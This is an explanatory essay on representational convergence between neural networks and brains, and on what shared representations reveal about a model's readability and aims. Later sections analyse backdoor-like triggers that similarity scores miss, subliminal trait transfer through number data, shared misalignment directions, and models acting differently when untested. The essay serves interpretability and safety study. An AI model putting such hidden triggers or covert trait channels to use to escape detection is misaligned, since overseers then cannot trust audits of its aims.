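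The difference in geometry between networks and the brain concerns what each represents. Researchers usually test the match by predicting brain activity from a network's units. Muzellec and Kar (2026) did the reverse and found it harder, which suggests that the networks represent things the brain doesn't. Recording from only a sample of neurons could produce some of the difference in difficulty, but it wouldn't by itself explain why networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images were easier to predict from the brain than ordinary ones.

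Mineault reconciles this with the evidence for shared dimensions by pointing out that the usual methods give most weight to directions with large variation. Brains and networks can share a small core and still have many other directions that these methods barely detect because each varies only a little. The same caution applies to Hebart's 50 dimensions, since properties that vary little across the photographs have little effect on the table of similarities. So the dimensions that people could name may partly be the ones that were easiest to find.

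### Patterns that networks share and people can't see

Some of those faint directions are useful to a network. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used the term "non-robust features" for patterns that help predict an image's label but can be reversed by tiny changes to the image. They altered photographs in ways a person wouldn't notice but that made a classifier mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. They then labelled that altered photograph "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabelled. But a new network trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about what cats look like in photographs.

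Separately trained networks often rely on the same patterns, which is why an image altered to fool one network frequently fools others. Networks can therefore converge on patterns that are really there, at least in the photographs, but that people can't see. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a shared representation must be readable by people.

A defender of natural abstractions could reasonably reply that a learner that had to cope with more noise and more varied cameras should stop using patterns that a slight change to the pixels destroys, because such information doesn't survive at a distance. Muzellec and Kar's result fits this, since training a network to ignore such patterns made it more predictable from brain activity. But if the reply is right, readability depends on how networks are trained, and capability alone doesn't guarantee it.

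### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Some concepts fall between those people already have and patterns they can't see, because people don't have them but could learn them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess system, which learned by playing against itself rather than from human games.

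"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" searched AlphaZero's internal states for directions that separate the moves it prefers from plausible but worse alternatives. The study kept a direction only if another network played better after learning from positions that illustrate it, and if the direction contained something that human games don't. Each remaining direction was then turned into a set of puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions.

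Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles before and after studying these solutions, and all four did better afterwards (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers call the study a small proof of concept, and with four players, some of the improvement could have come from practice at this type of puzzle.

Nobody gave the players a name or verbal explanation for any concept. They mainly gained readability in the second sense, since they became better at finding the move AlphaZero would choose. Their comments also suggested some explicit understanding, though MIT Technology Review found it hard to judge how complete that understanding was, according to a November summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

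The result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about AlphaZero as a whole, because the grandmasters were shown only concepts that another learner had already picked up from examples. Concepts that failed this check for teachability might be much harder for a person to learn. The grandmasters were also among the best chess players in the world, and most people would probably have made no progress on the same puzzles.

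Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess model, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. They call the deeper representations alien, which may be too strong. Later layers have to produce a move, and they could drop or rearrange information about the centre once earlier layers have used it. A person's final choice of move might not reveal much about the centre either. Still, if the layers closest to the move are the hardest to describe in human terms, familiar concepts from the early layers won't explain how the model plays.

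### Why a match supplies no names

Even if two models matched perfectly, we wouldn't know from the match what either one represents. If we removed the words from the five-word example, models A and B would each have five unlabelled points, with two close together on one side, two close together on the other, and a fifth apart from the rest. We could still match each point in A exactly to its counterpart in B. But we couldn't tell from the match that the pairs are pets and vehicles, because five cities or five chemicals could have the same distances.

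Names for the dimensions have to come from outside the comparison. In Hebart's study, the team used similarity scores to choose which dimensions to show raters, who looked at photographs and named what each dimension meant.

If someone has already named a feature in one model, researchers can apply that name to a closely matching feature in another model and then check that it fits, so convergence would save them work. But suppose both models have a feature that is active on the same 200 texts, and nobody can say what those texts have in common. The match is evidence that the feature isn't an accident of one training run, but it gives researchers no new examples to help them work out what the feature represents.

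Sparse autoencoders also sometimes produce features that look meaningful even when the network has random weights, because text has structure that a random network largely preserves. An easily named feature, such as "legal citations", may therefore reflect the structure of the documents more than anything the model has learned.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people had given up too early on reading networks directly. Researchers usually explain confusing neurons by superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons packs unrelated features together. On that view, a researcher has to train something like a sparse autoencoder to separate them. Cammarata calls this view mostly a misreading and proposes a different working hypothesis.

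The best-known example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in October by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Other neurons seem to have started with one meaning and expanded to related ones. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

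In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activity.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize concisely. Shone and Dunlap, working separately at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The neuron for "John" has two uses, but they seldom apply at the same time, and the surrounding text usually makes clear which one does.

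If these findings hold up, they make readability look less dependent on convergence. Only 1 to 5% of neurons in GPT-2 had close counterparts in copies trained from different random starting weights. Qwen3 is a much newer and larger model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a neuron could easily have one clear function in its own model and no exact counterpart in others. People might then be able to interpret a network that shares few individual neurons with others, but they would have to interpret each network separately.

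Not everyone accepts the evidence. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may refer to different kinds of readability, since someone could name nine-tenths of a model's neurons and still understand very little of what they do together.

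The "iy" neuron also shows that naming a neuron may not be enough to predict what it responds to. Its response to "do it yourself" makes sense once we know how the neuron developed, but someone who had only the label would not have predicted it.

### Readable by entry, unmanageable as a whole

The number of neurons a model uses at once makes the strictest kind of readability much harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 language models must keep active for each token to keep their prediction loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The 2.9% limit comes from a Goodfire test in which one model kept about 8% of the neurons in its experts, the parts of the network it switches on for a given token.

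Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number in use still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
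| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Suppose every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description that took five seconds to read. Reading the 286,000 descriptions for a single token would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The reader would then have to work out how those neurons affect one another, and they form about 40 billion pairs.

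One possible reason the number grows comes from Cammarata's image models. A small network may have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many specific cars. Each neuron's description becomes more precise, but there are more descriptions to read. If language models behave the same way, larger ones could be harder to follow as a whole even though their individual neurons are easier to name.

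Sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty, and they also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's states at one layer with an autoencoder's output typically made the model predict as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Autoencoders have changed since then, but one whose features all make sense to people can still omit much of what the model uses.

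*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* challenges the assumption that a large enough list of features would completely describe a model. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* treats single directions as fragments of larger curved shapes, and adds that researchers need to know what computations the network performs on those shapes. For example, a list with a separate entry for each day of the week wouldn't show that the model arranges the days in a circle, or that it moves two steps round the circle to work out what day comes two days after Saturday.

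People could still understand a representation at a coarser level, just as they understand much about economies without following every purchase. Shone and Dunlap found that although a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, those neurons tend to represent concepts related to the fact, so a person could reasonably treat them as a group. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, hopes that tools, perhaps based on AI, could divide solutions that physicists can't follow into manageable pieces. But such a summary must omit most of the detail, so its readers need some way to check that it hasn't left out anything important.

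### Readable because people wrote the text

Language models learn by predicting what people write, which also favors human concepts, whether or not those concepts match the structure of reality. To continue a film review, a model has to track whether the reviewer liked the film, because that opinion affects the next words. It would also have to track astrological signs to continue a horoscope, even though the signs predict nothing about people's lives. Two companies' models could therefore share many readable concepts just because both learned from human writing.

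This matters later in training, when companies increasingly reward models for results, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that runs. Such rewards don't require the model to use the concepts a person would use. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since it had no human games to imitate and developed ideas that world champions had to study.

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model that has learned from trillions of words starts any further training with human concepts, and changing them may be slower than using them. How far the model moves away from them probably depends on how long the training lasts and how closely the rewards are tied to human judgement.

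Researchers could measure this by saving copies of a model throughout its reward training. For each copy, they would check what share of its features people can describe, and how well those descriptions predict its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. They would also check whether the features people can't describe appear in a second company's model trained on similar rewards. If such features became more common and appeared in both models, the models would be converging on representations that people can't read.

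## What shared representations reveal about a model's aims

The arguments for convergence are reasons why models might represent the world in the same way, but they don't cover what a model does with its representations. To predict text, a language model has to keep track of whether a claim is false and what the person making it wants to hear. It could use that information to correct people or to flatter them. If the second company's model had almost the same representations as the first, the team would still have to find out whether it corrects people or flatters them.

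### The same state with opposite outputs

Suppose two models compute exactly the same hidden state h(x) for every input x. Each then takes a weighted sum of its coordinates to decide how to respond:

score in model A = w · h(x)

score in model B = −w · h(x)

The model disputes the user's claim when the score is positive and agrees with it when the score is negative. Let the second coordinate of h(x) be 1 for a false claim and −1 for a true one, and let w = (0, 1). Model A then disputes false claims and agrees with true ones, while model B does the reverse.

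Every similarity measure gives a perfect match at this layer, because none of them uses w. The measures would also give a perfect match at the next step, where B's scores are the opposite of A's, because reflecting the scores about zero leaves all the distances between inputs the same. A probe for false claims would also work equally well in both models. Steering would reveal the difference, since adding (0, 1) to the hidden state makes A more likely to dispute a claim and B less likely.

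Braun and colleagues prove that the same hidden representations can support different functions in their linear networks. Anyone who talked to models A and B would quickly notice the difference, but it would be harder to detect if the models differed only in situations that nobody tested.

### Differences that an average hides

Now suppose two models are identical except that one input in 10,000, perhaps a prompt containing a particular date, puts the second into a different internal state. Researchers compare them on 1,024 ordinary inputs, the number in the original Wikipedia experiment. The chance that none of these contains the trigger is

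(1 − 1/10,000)^1,024 ≈ 0.90

so about nine comparisons in ten will give a perfect score.

The tenth will usually include one triggered input. With k = 10, that input may lose all ten neighbours, which lowers the average by 1/1,024. It also drops out of about ten other inputs' neighbour lists and appears in about ten new ones, and each of these 20 changes lowers the average by a tenth as much. The neighbour score therefore falls by about 3/1,024, from 1 to 0.997. CKA falls by about 0.002 if the triggered state is roughly as long as the others. Two companies' models never score 1 even without the trigger, so nobody would notice either change.

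A larger sample solves only part of the problem. A sample of 30,000 inputs has a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, but triggered inputs still make up only one in 10,000, so they barely change the average. Researchers would have to examine the inputs on which the models agree least, and models will disagree on many inputs for harmless reasons. If the trigger is something like a password, ordinary text may never contain it.

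CKA's emphasis on directions with large variation, which hid the damage to BERT, can also hide a difference that affects every input. Suppose one model's representations vary along two directions, one for the subject of the text, with a variance of 10, and one for what the model is trying to do, with a variance of 1. A second model has the first direction but lacks the other entirely. The CKA between them is

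10² / √((10² + 1²) × 10²) ≈ 0.995

because CKA squares the variances. The corresponding score based on Procrustes distance uses the variances themselves and gives 10 / √((10 + 1) × 10), or about 0.95.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, showed a similar effect with recordings from monkeys' brains. They adjusted random noise until it was nearly as similar to the recordings as possible. In one set of recordings, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of what they saw. Even when CKA was close to its maximum of 1, a decoder identified the task less accurately from the adjusted noise than from the recordings, so the noise was missing some of the information about which task the monkey was doing.

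### Information that models share but may not use

A shared representation also reveals little about aims if the models don't act on it. *Use and usability* (2026), a work on what different fields mean by "representation", points out that a decoder may extract information that has no effect on the system containing it.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's states whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probe to other models, where it was right 66% of the time on average. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of a model's answers, or 5.5% in a second test on 224 problems that at least ten of the models had solved.

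This is limited evidence that models hold information they don't use. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe had found little information to remove. A model can also answer a question without representing whether it will be right. Some shared information does affect behaviour, since refusal directions did so when carried between models.

In the same study, pairs of models had more similar internal states on problems where they gave different answers (a CKA of 0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Their states were also more alike on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly on hard problems, which makes their states more alike.

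The study also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. This would fit with models representing a problem in similar ways and then diverging as they turn that representation into an answer. But the study also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Untrained models had a higher CKA than trained ones, the same reversal that Cárdenas Piepereit found. The groups of hard and easy problems had only about 200 items each, few enough to inflate raw CKA. The study is a good reason not to infer behaviour from CKA, but its account of where models diverge needs checking with other measures.

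### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits may depend on details that separately trained models don't share. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then often named cats as its favourite animal. They didn't find the effect between models that started training from different random weights.

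Their explanation is that a student with the same starting weights gets pulled towards the teacher whatever the data are about. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J(x) be a table of how much each output for input x changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce its squared error against these outputs, its own weights change by about ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between the two changes is

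Δ · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖²

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change can't be negative, so the step never points away from that change, even if x is only a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J(x), so the overlap may be negative.

This suggested that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights, but later experiments found that it doesn't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and measured how far those students' probability of naming it rose above that of a matched control. These are the results for models from the Pythia family with 160 million parameters:

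| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is much stronger within one model than across models, and sharing the starting weights preserves only a small part of that advantage. Changing only the order of the training data reduces the median gain from 35.3 points to 6. In OLMo models, the median gain was 9.6 points within one model and 2.1 to 3.4 points across models, with no clear benefit from shared starting weights.

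The advantage for matching models disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. But these are a much more direct channel, because they include the probabilities of animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal stopped almost all transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

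The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model while leaving the original weights fixed. In one test, a Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers left out the standard instructions that had preceded its training examples, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. But Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia with all the weights trained, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

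Two language models surely both represent cats, but they probably don't share the accidental connection between cats and certain numbers. Subliminal learning therefore shows that a model can acquire a trait through connections that people wouldn't notice in the data and that another model may barely have. It doesn't show that aims in general lie outside what models share. A company that trains a new model on an older one's outputs could pass on a trait through such connections, especially if both come from the same base model.

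### A common direction for misbehaviour

Other work suggests that some bad tendencies do have a common representation. Harmful medical advice in the training data, like the insecure code in Syed's experiment, can make a model misbehave more broadly. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared models that had learned to misbehave from different datasets. They extracted a direction for misbehaviour from each model's average internal states. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities above 0.8, and they could use a direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. If this held generally, a single probe might detect harmful tendencies regardless of how a model had acquired them.

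Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the similarity extends to some of the components involved. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's state towards that copy's direction for misbehaviour. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Swapping the three shared heads' outputs between copies preserved much of their effect. The final tests used only nine prompts, but replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had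 much less effect.

However, all three datasets consist of bad advice, which may be part of what the copies have in common. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared a wider range of data. In an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.04. In a Qwen model, just rewriting the medical advice as computer code lowered the cosine with the original direction to 0.46.

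The difference affects behaviour too. The OLMo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A team that removed the wrong direction could therefore make a model more misaligned.

These comparisons are also easier than the one the team faces, because copies of one model start with the same coordinates. When Syed tested models from different companies, random directions often also removed much of the unwanted code. The evidence therefore supports a common direction for some kinds of misbehaviour in closely related models, but not a universal one.

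Some evidence suggests that different models' preferences also converge. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that more capable language models have more similar preferences, expressed as numerical values for different outcomes. Convergence may therefore have some relevance to aims. But similar training text, or companies' similar efforts to make their models helpful, could produce the same trend. Measuring preferences also doesn't show whether a model would make the same choices when it had no reason to think anyone was testing it.

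### Looking for aims in a shared vocabulary

Shared representations could still help researchers look for a model's aims, even if they don't determine those aims. A model that pursues something probably has to represent it. If models have the same concepts, researchers could catalogue those concepts once, then check which ones each new model's plans depend on.

Wentworth extends this idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which proposes finding a model's concept of what people want it to do, finding the part of the model that searches for ways to reach a goal, and making that concept the goal of the search. Wentworth explicitly assumes that natural abstractions exist and that the model contains a general search process whose goal can be changed.

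In the comments, several readers doubt the second assumption. One cites Stockfish, a chess program that relies on many shortcuts for judging who is likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, most of those shortcuts would be useless. A model built like this might have its goal spread through all of its habits instead of stored in one place. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal, and that people manage to pursue whatever new tasks they are given at work. Both kinds of system seem possible, and similarity scores don't distinguish between them.

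*an ontology of representations limits of universality* describes the hope that a capable model will form a concept of human values just by learning about people, so that researchers need only find and use it. The essay argues that convergence doesn't justify this hope, partly because today's models learn from data that people chose and measured. Even if a model has the concept, it may not pursue those values, since a successful fraudster also needs a good understanding of what people value.

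For a search through shared concepts to find every aim that matters, all of these would have to be true:

- The shared vocabulary has a term for everything the model might pursue. A feature that only one model has could otherwise hold the aim, and even a shared feature is little use if people can't read it.
- The aim appears in the model's internal states. An aim that exists only in later weights, like the minus sign in model B, or that is spread over many habits, has no entry to find.
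- The inputs include the situations in which the aim becomes active.
- The map between models preserves the relevant direction, even if states vary little along it.
- Researchers can tell whether the model is pursuing a concept, avoiding it or only keeping track of it.

Experiments can test the last of these directly by changing the state and observing what the model does. Convergence would help most with the first and perhaps the fourth. It wouldn't help with the third, because two models could have identical concepts and still differ in when they act on them. A search that finds no harmful aim is therefore reassuring only if all these conditions hold, though finding one is useful even if some of them fail.
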